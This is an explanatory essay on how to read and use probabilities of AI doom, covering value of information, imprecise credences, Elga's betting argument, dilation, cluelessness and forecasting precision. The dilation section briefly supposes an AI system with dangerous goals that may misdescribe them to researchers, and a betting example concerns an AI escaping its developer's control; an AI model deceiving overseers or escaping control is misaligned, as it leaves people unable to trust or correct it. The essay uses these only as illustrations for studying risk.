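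In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed 75 questions of this kind from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. A separate group of eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions due to be settled in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Informativeness here measures how far forecasters expect their probabilities to move, which a distribution over future credences also describes, but it can't show that they would be right to move that far.

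### What learning p is worth

Suppose society can avoid doom by permanently giving up superintelligence. Let doom be a loss of 1 and this safe option a loss of 0.7. A, B and C each expect a loss of 0.8 from going ahead, so all three would choose the safe option.

Now suppose they can learn p before choosing. A learns nothing new, so A's expected loss stays at 0.7. B would go ahead if p were 0.6 and choose safety if it were 1, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. C would go ahead in the 20% of cases where p is 0, losing nothing, and choose safety in the rest, losing 0.7, for an expected loss of 0.56. Learning p is therefore worth 0 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.14 to C. Learning whether doom would actually happen would be worth 0.14 to each of them, and for C it is the same information as p.

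The spread is only a rough guide to these values. Consider two more people with a mean of 80%:

| Distribution of p | Spread | Value of learning p |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 on 0.7, 1/3 on 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1/3 on 0.6, 2/3 on 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The person in the top row would never do better by going ahead, because p can't be below 0.7. Information is valuable only if it might change the decision, and its value depends on how much of the distribution lies past the threshold and how far past. If the safe option meant a loss of only 0.5, learning p would be worth nothing to B either.

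### Exploring before committing

People can sometimes learn p only by taking the risk. Chapman (2013), in *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, illustrates this with gambling boxes that take a $1 coin and pay out either $2 or nothing. A brown box pays out with probability 0.45. Two green boxes look alike, but one pays out with probability 0.9 and the other never does. A player draws a box at random and can put in up to 100 coins.

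Whether the box is brown or green, the first coin has a 45% chance of a payout and loses 10 cents on average. A player with a brown box should keep all 100 coins, but one with a green box should try the box, because one payout proves that it is the good box, where each further coin gains 80 cents on average.

The player should stop after two failures, an answer Chapman leaves as an exercise. After one failure, the chance of having the good box falls from 1/2 to 1/11, but with 99 coins left to play, the possible gain still justifies another try. After two failures, the chance is 1/101, too low to justify a third. This plan leaves the player with about $139 on average, compared with $100 for someone who never plays.

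Chapman took this as proof that a single probability can fail to capture what someone knows. Several commenters replied that ordinary expected utility solves the puzzle if the player compares whole strategies instead of single coins. One listed every strategy for a player with a green box and two coins. The best is to insert the second coin only if the first pays out, which leaves the player with $2.26 on average. Chapman agreed that this works but answered that such strategies already involve reasoning about probabilities of probabilities.

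This is mostly a dispute about where to record the spread. To compare strategies, the player needs a probability for each sequence of results, and those probabilities already reflect the spread. Two payouts in a row have a probability of 40.5% with a green box and 20.25% with a brown one. Both methods need more information than the 45% chance that the first coin pays out.

A failed test of a green box costs only a dollar. An AI developer can explore this way only if its failures are survivable and have the same causes as a catastrophe would.

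### What a measure can change

The person who built the 2022 model of AI risk gives the example of a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. The new owner then hears that a bad electrician, Smith, wired some of the houses in the area. A house wired by Smith has a 50% risk, and any other house has a 1% risk. The owner may still put the risk at 10%, but it is now worth asking who wired the house.

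The owner could use a fire blanket, which reduces the damage from a fire in either kind of house, or replace the wiring, which turns one of Smith's houses into an ordinary one. Similarly, a measure to address AI risk may change the odds of doom within each possible world or change which world people end up in.

The urns from earlier, which split a 10% overall risk in three ways, show how much this matters. Suppose one measure halves the odds of drawing a red ball from whichever urn comes up, and another halves the chance of getting the more dangerous urn. The table shows how many percentage points each measure takes off the 10% risk.

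| Possible urns | Halving the odds within the urn | Halving the chance of the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% red | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| 19% or 1% red | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 99.1% or 0.1% red | 0.13 | 5.0 |

With the widest split, halving the odds within the urn achieves almost nothing, because the choice of urn nearly settles the draw. A wide spread implies that work on AI risk is futile, as people sometimes conclude, only if nobody can influence whether doom is almost certain or almost impossible.

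A critic of the 2022 model showed how one set of numbers can support both conclusions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that making AI safe is hopeless and a 25% chance that it is easy. If the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology, safety work can do little in either case. But the person may instead think that a few well-funded companies could handle the technology easily, and that it will probably be available to everyone, including developers with no safety staff. Limiting who can build it would then change the problem from hopeless to easy.

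To evaluate a measure, one should split the possibilities into cases according to things the measure can't change, then work out what it does in each case and average the results. A government that can limit access to the technology and a researcher who can only improve safety methods may need different splits, even if they agree on every probability.

### Does a wide spread justify delay?

When people are very unsure about a danger, whether they should wait until they know more depends on how they will learn. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) has a two-period model in which this can be calculated. Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. The expected value of using it for one period is then 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. Suppose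 also that benefits in the later period count for 0.9 of their value.

| How people find out about the harm | Can they stop using AI? | Best choice now | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Yes | Use it fully | −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.19 |
| Only by using AI | No | Do not use it | 0 |
| By waiting one period | Yes or no | Wait | 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.59 |

The uncertainty is the same in every row. When people can discover the harm only by using AI, and can reverse their choice, uncertainty favours going faster. Gans finds that even when they can't reverse it, a planner less worried than the one in this example may want to use AI on a small scale to learn.

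Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use AI. In their model, some industries may also be unable to stop using AI after a disaster. The best path in the model is to adopt AI slowly at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster and people become more confident that none is coming.

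Doom is irreversible, which weakens the case for learning about AI's harms by using it. The harms Gans has in mind are closer to job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and respond to. With a superintelligence, the first clear sign of harm could be the catastrophe itself. But delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn or prepare, and waiting may carry its own risks.

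Gan models a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month scenario, with safety research continuing. If that research is as productive as Gan assumes, the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose that productivity to match an AI Futures Project estimate, so the 40% isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. By the same formula, the risk would be 57% if safety research were half as productive. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would be about 76%, slightly higher than without a pause, because existing models would remain dangerous during the pause.

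Koh and Sanguanmoo model learning both from using a technology and from waiting. In their model, a company that scales up a technology gradually can still stop if bad news arrives. They show that a cap on the speed of scaling, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives society the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company privately learns. The cap is useful partly because the company doesn't bear all the harm it may cause. Neither the model nor a wide distribution for p(doom) determines how low the cap should be for AI.

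### Does a wide spread justify precaution?

Under the precautionary principle, as stated in the Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows people to act while they are uncertain, but it doesn't establish that greater uncertainty, at the same average risk, is a reason to do more.

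*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) tests a version of that step by comparing two societies that use a possibly toxic substance and agree on how dangerous it probably is. Only one expects research to reveal more, so its distribution over future credences is wider but has the same mean.

Expecting better information has two opposite effects. It gives the society a reason to do less now, because it can wait and match its efforts to the danger. But the society will also use more of the substance after good news, which exposes it to more risk later, and a prudent society prepares for that risk by cutting back today. Gollier and colleagues prove that expecting better information justifies more precaution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

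For a utility function v, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. In a family of functions that economists often use, these equal γ/x and (γ + 1)/x, where x is consumption and γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. The condition is then γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. With γ = 1, the expected news makes no difference. With γ = 2, a common choice, it justifies less precaution today. Gollier and Treich therefore say the advice to stay more flexible under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis. These results concern damage that reduces consumption, so they apply only loosely to extinction, but they show that a wide spread does not automatically favour early action.

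The size of the risk and the stakes give a much stronger reason for precaution. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who weighs the benefits of transformative AI against a one-off risk of immediate extinction would accept the risk only if it were below 0.28%. The estimates of A, B and C are all far above that threshold. Even with probabilities as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. A, B and C should also all pay the same amount for a measure that is certain to prevent doom, unless they dislike unknown probabilities as such (ambiguity aversion).

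Widening a distribution can also move its mean, as it does for some of the curves centred on 80%, and that shift changes the case for precaution.

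## Ranges read as sets of probabilities

Someone who says the probability of doom is "between 40% and 95%" may have in mind a distribution over that range. If they think every value in the range is equally likely, the averaging rule gives them a credence of 67.5%. But they may refuse to say how likely each value is, because they think nothing could justify such weights. Their answer is then an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities with no weights attached.

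### An opinion as a committee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has an exact credence in every claim, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If the person puts doom "between 40% and 95%", the members' credences cover every value in that range. They all think doom is more likely than drawing a heart from a pack of cards, so the person thinks so too. They disagree about whether it is more likely than a coin landing heads, so the person has no view on that, which is different from thinking the two equally likely.

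The averaging rule can't turn this set into a single credence, because a mean needs weights and the members have none.

The range leaves out some of the information in the set, because it doesn't show which probabilities go together. The range for doom is 40% to 95%, so the range for no doom is 5% to 60%. A member of the set that assigns 40% to doom assigns 60% to no doom. No member combines 40% for doom with 5% for no doom, although the two ranges alone would allow it.

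The range is also not a list of the values that p might have. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) describes a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which a fair coin decides between an urn of blue balls and an urn of red ones. The chance of drawing blue from the chosen urn is either 0 or 1, but Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, says the credence in blue should be exactly 50%. Similarly, C puts 80% on p = 1 and 20% on p = 0, and so has a precise credence of 80%.

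### Thin evidence

The usual argument for sets is that thin evidence does not single out one number. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence can give a probability a more substantial basis, which he called weight, without changing the probability itself. A 50% credence in heads has a lot of weight if the coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, but almost none if the coin's bias is unknown and nobody has tossed it. Joyce would represent the first opinion by the single number 50% and the second by the whole range from 0 to 100%. The statistician Peter Walley likewise held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence.

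Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that seems to favour sets of probabilities, although he goes on to argue against them. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Neither 18% nor 54% nor 91% seems the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and thinking faster would not help. Keynes thought the same about the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". AI doom looks more like the bag than a coin toss, since it has neither a record of past cases nor an obvious symmetry between outcomes.

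A single distribution can also record the weight of evidence through its resilience, meaning how little new evidence would move the probability. Someone who starts with a flat distribution over the untested coin's bias and sees one head moves from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head would move them only to 50.5%. So someone who says "80%, and wide" has already said that their evidence is thin. The argument for sets also depends on the claim that the evidence is too thin to justify any single distribution.

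The width of a range is also an unreliable measure of how little someone knows. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, and the range for the probability of heads may still be wide. A range of 40% to 95% for AI catastrophe could likewise come from many strong arguments on both sides.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published a puzzle in 1961 in which people seem to act on sets of probabilities. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

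| Bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No exact credences fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than blue. Yellow appears in both bets of the second comparison, so the second preference requires blue to be more probable than red. But both preferences make sense for someone who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

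This dislike of unknown chances, called ambiguity aversion, differs from a low credence. Someone with a 10% credence in blue would avoid betting on blue but gladly bet against it, while an ambiguity-averse person is reluctant to do either. With a range of 40% to 95% for doom, a very cautious person would pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if doom occurs and at most 5 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 40% would pay 40 cents and 60 cents for the same tickets.

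Ellsberg's pattern has appeared in many experiments, although some suggest it is rarer than people usually think. It may also have a simpler cause. People offered a bet in real life have reason to suspect that the other side knows something they don't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this suspicion can lead someone with exact credences to make the same choices.

### Choosing a safety measure

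A person with an exact credence can choose by expected value, but a set of probabilities requires another rule. Chandler describes five such rules in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and a simple choice about AI shows how much their recommendations can differ.

Suppose doom counts as a loss of 100, and a government puts the probability of doom at 40% to 95% if it carries on as now. A safety programme would mean a loss of 30 and halve the risk. Giving up superintelligence would mean a loss of 70 and remove the risk.

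| Option | Expected loss at 40% | At 70% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Safety programme | 50 | 65 | 77.5 |
| Give up superintelligence | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Carrying on is best below 60%, the programme is best between 60% and 80%, and giving up is best above 80%.

The worst-case rule selects giving up because its largest expected loss is 70, compared with 95 and 77.5 for the other two options. A best-case rule compares the smallest expected losses instead and selects carrying on. All three options are permitted if an option only has to be best according to at least one member of the set, but none qualifies if it has to be best according to every member.

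A milder way of requiring agreement, called maximality, excludes an option only when one alternative is better at every probability in the range. It permits all three options here, and it can also permit options that are not best at any probability. Suppose a larger programme costs 50 and removes 72% of the risk. The "some member" rule excludes it because it is not best at any probability. Maximality permits it because it beats carrying on and the smaller programme at 95%, and beats giving up at 40%, so no single alternative is better throughout the range.

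If the original programme cost 15 instead of 30, its expected loss would run from 35 to 62.5. It would then be the best of the three original options at every probability in the range, so all these rules would select it. A range makes the decision harder only when the best option changes within it.

The worst-case rule makes the government act as if doom had a probability of 95%. But it would make the government value a ticket that pays out on doom as if the probability were 40%, because which end of the range is worst depends on the choice. So no single credence is equivalent to a range combined with this rule.

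The more permissive rules leave a choice open even after one option improves slightly. If the programme's cost fell from 30 to 29, they would still permit all three options, whereas someone who had been indifferent between the programme and another option would now prefer the programme.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable. Suppose Nadia has a range of 40% to 95% for the claim that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030, a claim that people will probably still be around to settle. She cares only about money. She knows that she will be offered bet A and then immediately bet B, and that her opinion won't change in between.

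| | If the AI escapes | If it doesn't | Worth taking at a credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $30 | Win $70 | Below 70% |
| Bet B | Win $40 | Lose $60 | Above 60% |
| Both | Win $10 | Win $10 | Of any size |

(Elga's own stakes are $10 and $15, which make bet B worth taking above 40%. A range that starts at 40% needs a different pair, and he notes that a suitable pair exists for every range.)

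Anyone with an exact credence will take at least one of the bets, because every credence is below 70% or above 60%. Nadia's committee disagrees about each bet. Bet A is worth $30 at 40% and −$25 at 95%, while bet B is worth −$20 at 40% and $35 at 95%. If each bet is therefore optional for her, as it seems natural to say, she may refuse both and leave with nothing, when taking both would have given her $10 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and he challenges defenders of sets to find a plausible rule that forbids it.

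Nadia could bet as if her credence were 67.5%, the midpoint of her range. She would then take both bets, but she would also have to value a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true at exactly 67.5 cents. Elga asks why evidence too thin to fix an exact credence should fix an exact price.

Her first choice could instead narrow her range. Refusing A would remove every probability below 70%, and the rest would all favour B. But Nadia would then have changed her opinion because of her own choice, without any new evidence.

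Nadia could also keep her range and plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga argues that once she has refused A, she faces the same gains and losses as someone who was only ever offered B, and that person is free to refuse. Since Nadia cares about money and not about keeping to plans, he sees no reason why she must take B.

### Replies to Elga

Chandler proves that the worst-case rule never permits a person to refuse both bets if they expect to remember the first choice, keep the same opinion and choose rationally the second time. Nadia can see this by working backwards. If she refuses A, the worst case for B is a loss of $20, so she will refuse B and end with nothing. If she takes A, adding B guarantees her $10, while keeping A alone could lose her $25, so she will take B. Since $10 is better than nothing, she takes A at the start. The rule also passes Elga's comparison, because if she did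 refuse A, she would treat B exactly as she would if it were the only offer.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not work against the worst-case rule, but he points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

The "some member" rule and maximality do permit Nadia to refuse both. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele regard such rules as legitimate, and that they argue that the rule Chandler relies on has counterintuitive results in other decisions. They also think that Elga's argument, if it worked, would prove too much, because it would rule out incomparable goods of any kind. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they could have been, but few people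 would conclude that this person must have an exact rate of exchange between music and law.

Much of the dispute is about whether Nadia faces one choice or two. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum discussion of Elga's paper, a commenter says he would refuse either side of a bet on an unfamiliar sports match, but would take both sides if the odds guaranteed a profit. If Nadia could choose at the start between A, B, both and neither, every member of her committee would prefer both to neither, so even maximality would rule out refusing both. In Elga's case, though, she can no longer take both once she has refused A. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, object that Elga fails to distinguish choosing a whole plan from choosing one step at a time. The two are equivalent for exact credences but not for sets.

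So the argument doesn't rule out sets of probabilities, but their defenders have to either allow that a rational person may pass up a sure gain or adopt the worst-case rule, under which a person will sometimes pay to avoid information.

### When learning widens the range

The reason for avoiding information is an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a coin. Suppose someone has a range of 40% to 95% for a claim X. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin to hide which side is heads. The friend then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and tosses the coin.

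Before seeing the result, the person has a credence of exactly 50% in heads. Seeing either side of the coin turns that credence into a wide range. If "X" is showing, the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. The toss was fair and is no evidence about X, so the range for X is still 40% to 95%, and the range for heads is now the same. If "not X" is showing, the coin landed heads if and only if X is false, so the range for heads is 5% to 60%.

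Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose researchers know that the chance a system has dangerous goals is exactly 50%, but know only that the chance it will describe its goals truthfully is between 40% and 95%, whatever those goals are. If they ask it and it answers "dangerous", their range for dangerous goals becomes 40% to 95%. If it answers "safe", the range becomes 5% to 60%.

White thinks dilation counts against sets, because a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, and here the exact 50% is certain to become a range. But every member of the committee satisfies that rule. The member who gives X a probability of 95% expects to end up at either 95% or 5% for heads, with equal probability, which averages to 50%.

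White also finds it odd that seemingly irrelevant writing on a coin should affect anyone's confidence in heads. The writing is irrelevant only for a member of the set that puts X at exactly 50%. Pedersen and Wheeler stress that dilation can't occur when a person knows the two events are independent. They argue that the most startling examples depend on treating the events as independent when the set of probabilities allows a connection.

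These replies make dilation less mysterious, but it still causes a problem for decision making. Suppose the person can bet on heads, winning $60 or losing $50. Before they look at the coin, the bet is worth $5. After they see "X", its value at the low end of the range is 0.4 × $60 − 0.6 × $50 = −$6, and after they see "not X" it is even lower. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would refuse the bet after looking, so they should be willing to pay almost $5 to avoid looking first. No one with an exact credence in X would pay anything to avoid looking.

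### The range from 0 to 1

Rinard argues against the view, held by some defenders of sets of probabilities, that a person with no evidence about a claim should have the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one urn contains only green marbles and nobody has any information about the colours in a second urn. Rinard holds that people should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn, so every probability function in the set must assign that draw a higher probability than drawing green from the second. No function can then assign 100% to green from the second urn, so the range for that draw can't include 1.

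Leaving out just the end points doesn't solve the problem. A third urn might hold a million marbles, all green except one. People should still be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the mystery urn, so every member of the set must give green from the mystery urn a probability below 99.9999%.

Her other objection is that someone who starts with the full range can never learn. Suppose all the marbles in an urn are green, or else exactly a tenth of them are. If a member gives "all green" a probability of q, then after one green marble the member gives it

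q / (0.1 + 0.9q).

This leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and still covers every value in between, so the range remains 0 to 1. It would stay that wide even after someone drew four billion green marbles in a row, when any sensible person would be nearly certain that every marble in the urn is green.

Walley accepted this result as appropriate for complete ignorance, which he regarded as a trivial state. He recommended starting with a range slightly narrower than 0 to 100%, so that people can learn from evidence. Someone whose range for "all green" is 40% to 95% moves to between 87% and 99.5% after one green marble. The objection therefore applies to a range of 0 to 100%, but not to one of 40% to 95%.

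The problem with the narrower range is that its end points look as arbitrary as a single number would. There is no obvious reason to choose 40% over 42%, for example. Rinard's solution is to interpret the range as a weaker claim. "Between 40% and 95%" would then mean only that the person's credence is definitely not below 40% or above 95%, and would leave open how the numbers inside the range relate to what they believe. "Between 30% and 97%" would also be true of them, but less informative. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, also treats imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness, and argues that it therefore avoids Elga's argument. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, accepts that the end points are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

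### Cluelessness about the far future

Recent defenders of sets often write about the far future. DiGiovanni imagines someone with a range of 45% to 65% for the claim that pausing AI would lower existential risk. The range includes 50%, so if a pause could do equal amounts of good and harm, maximality permits both supporting and opposing it. More of the range lies above 50% than below, but this makes no difference because the probabilities in the range have no weights. Both options would still be permitted if a public letter in favour of a pause went from 34,000 signatures to 40,000.

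A wide range for the probability of doom doesn't create this problem by itself. The safety programme halves the risk at every probability from 40% to 95%, so it helps under every member of the set, and the members differ only on whether it is worth the price. In the pause example, the measure helps under some members but not others.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, extends the problem to every action. He argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect its total consequences to be better. But those consequences extend across the whole future, and people describe many of them only crudely and have never thought of others. He concludes that the values of any two actions are too imprecise to compare, so impartial altruism can't justify preferring any action to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. The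 argument concerns all the consequences of an action, so someone could accept it and still have an exact credence in doom by 2100.

One objection is that people's intuitions about which action is better are probably at least slightly more reliable than chance, which would be enough to favour one action. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence of this for effects on the far future, and that intuitions may systematically follow something other than the truth, such as which possibilities people find interesting. Another objection is that the unknown effects should cancel out. He answers that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out, and that each new discovery about them would upset the balance anyway.

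The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also have consequences nobody has thought of, yet people aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that everyday comparisons mostly don't. This is a principled boundary, but people can reasonably disagree about which side of it a decision falls on. Work to reduce AI risk before 2100, for example, has some effects that researchers can study and others that depend on everything that happens afterwards.

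In August 2026, an online forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), it drew 76 essays, the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize, and the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because their minds had "not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument withstands the critiques.

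## Is a single number useful?

Someone who has an exact probability of AI catastrophe in mind has to decide whether to share it. Listeners might learn very little from the number, or mistake it for a measurement. People argued about whether to state single probabilities for wars and elections long before they argued about it for AI, and they could check those forecasts against what happened.

### Three coins at 50%

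The blogger Scott Alexander defends stating numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases. The first is a fair coin. The second is a coin that is probably biased, but you don't know towards which side. The third may not be a coin, but a roulette wheel or an election whose two outcomes someone has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". The answer is 50% each time, although you know a great deal about the first case and almost nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that a probability is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows.

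He points out that ordinary language works the same way. "No" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of studies support the answer about vaccines, while nobody has ever suggested that monkey blood causes autism. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence a "no" or a 50% is based on can ask.

Under the averaging rule, the first toss has a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for a biased coin that is equally likely to have a 25% or 75% chance of heads. The difference in what we know about the coins matters only from the second toss. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to 62.5% for the biased coin but stays at 50% for the fair one.

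Alexander also argues that numbers are clearer than words. An engineer might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and say the same about the Andromeda galaxy, although reaching Pluto would take extraordinary luck and reaching Andromeda would take new physics. Listeners also interpret the same word differently. When people put a number on "possible", the middle half of their answers can span 43 percentage points.

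### What rounding costs

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story and then tests a common defence of vague language, that finer estimates would only add arbitrary detail.

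Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded these forecasts to match the coarser vocabularies that analysts use, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts. A phrase like "we assess" divides the probability scale into two parts, since it implies only that a claim is probably true. Low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three, and the official list of terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely" divides it into seven.

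Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This held for several scoring rules and didn't depend on extreme forecasts or short deadlines. The skill of making precise forecasts also wasn't limited to highly educated or numerate people.

The result could have gone the other way, because real forecasters are often overconfident and rounding might have helped them by pulling in their most extreme answers. For a forecaster who always knows the true probability p, rounding can only hurt, since rounding p to q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. The table shows how much rounding to the middle of each category would add to this forecaster's expected score if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without rounding, the expected score would be 0.167.

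| Vocabulary | Categories | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "We assess" | 2 | 0.021 |
| Levels of confidence | 3 | 0.009 |
| Terms such as "unlikely" | 7 | 0.002 |
| Whole percentages | 101 | Less than 0.00001 |

Judged by squared error, seven categories look almost good enough, but squared error barely penalizes mistakes about very small probabilities. Risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 both fall in the lowest category and are rounded to its midpoint, about 7%. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on forecasting atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

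Rounding to the middle of one of the seven categories would lose almost nothing for someone at 80%, because the second-highest category runs from 71% to 86% and its middle is 79%. It would lose far more for someone who puts doom at 0.1%. Both statements assume that people can forecast doom about as well as they forecast elections and missile tests, on questions that judges could settle within a few years at most. The study can't show whether that assumption is true.

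A credence and the strength of its basis need separate words. US intelligence agencies reported in 2017 that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had interfered in the American election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". In principle, confidence describes how good an analyst's grounds are, so one can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But Friedman and colleagues note that analysts often use confidence and probability interchangeably, so a reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency found the claim less probable or its evidence weaker. An estimate such as "80%, and wide" at least gives the probability separately from the strength of its basis.

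### About one bit

Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, asks his guests for their probability of it but doesn't think the exact figure matters. If everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, he says, arguing over whether it was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the question or give a figure he considers absurd, such as 0.1%.

He estimates that the answer gives him about one bit of useful information, as much as the reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely. He considers that bit important because people's policies seem to follow from it. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%.

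By this standard, most of the ambiguity in "centred near 80%, and wide" is harmless. The shapes considered earlier gave credences between 67% and 80%, all well inside Shapira's range, so he would learn nothing more from the spread.

### No base rate, no model, no track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with most of what Alexander says about unique events. But they argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't act on anyone's p(doom). If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation, which a forecaster's probability alone doesn't provide.

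They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is a record of similar cases, but AI catastrophe has no such record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also rely on a model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Models of AI progress often assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such models much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and they don't address loss of control.

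The remaining justification is the forecaster's track record. Predicting many elections correctly doesn't make someone an authority on aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe is just as remote from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. They add that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

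The figure of a trillion forecasts depends heavily on the two forecasters predicting different events. If they predict the same events, luck affects them almost equally and mostly cancels out, so about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still more than one person will make, so track records can't help much in choosing between 1% and one in a million. But the example applies much less to an estimate of 80%, because someone who often gave 80% to rare events would have a terrible record after a few dozen questions.

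Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate the estimates. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of 0 to something that then happens. They say a forecaster with a range in mind will therefore prefer its higher end. They add that scoring rules reward people for reporting the mean of a wide distribution, when the median might be closer to what they believe.

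For a single event, the mean of a person's distribution over the probability is their credence, so a rule that rewards reporting the mean doesn't encourage exaggeration. The mean can still look exaggerated to someone thinking in powers of ten. If a person gives equal weight to risks of 0.01% and 1%, their mean is 0.505%, which looks close to the top of the range on that scale.

Their points about who makes these estimates are stronger. They argue that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause within the AI safety community. This complicates Shapira's view of the Tegmark debate, since people may choose a side first and then a number that suits it. They also object to how policymakers use the figures, turning numbers that began as vague fears back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, for example, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling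 herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

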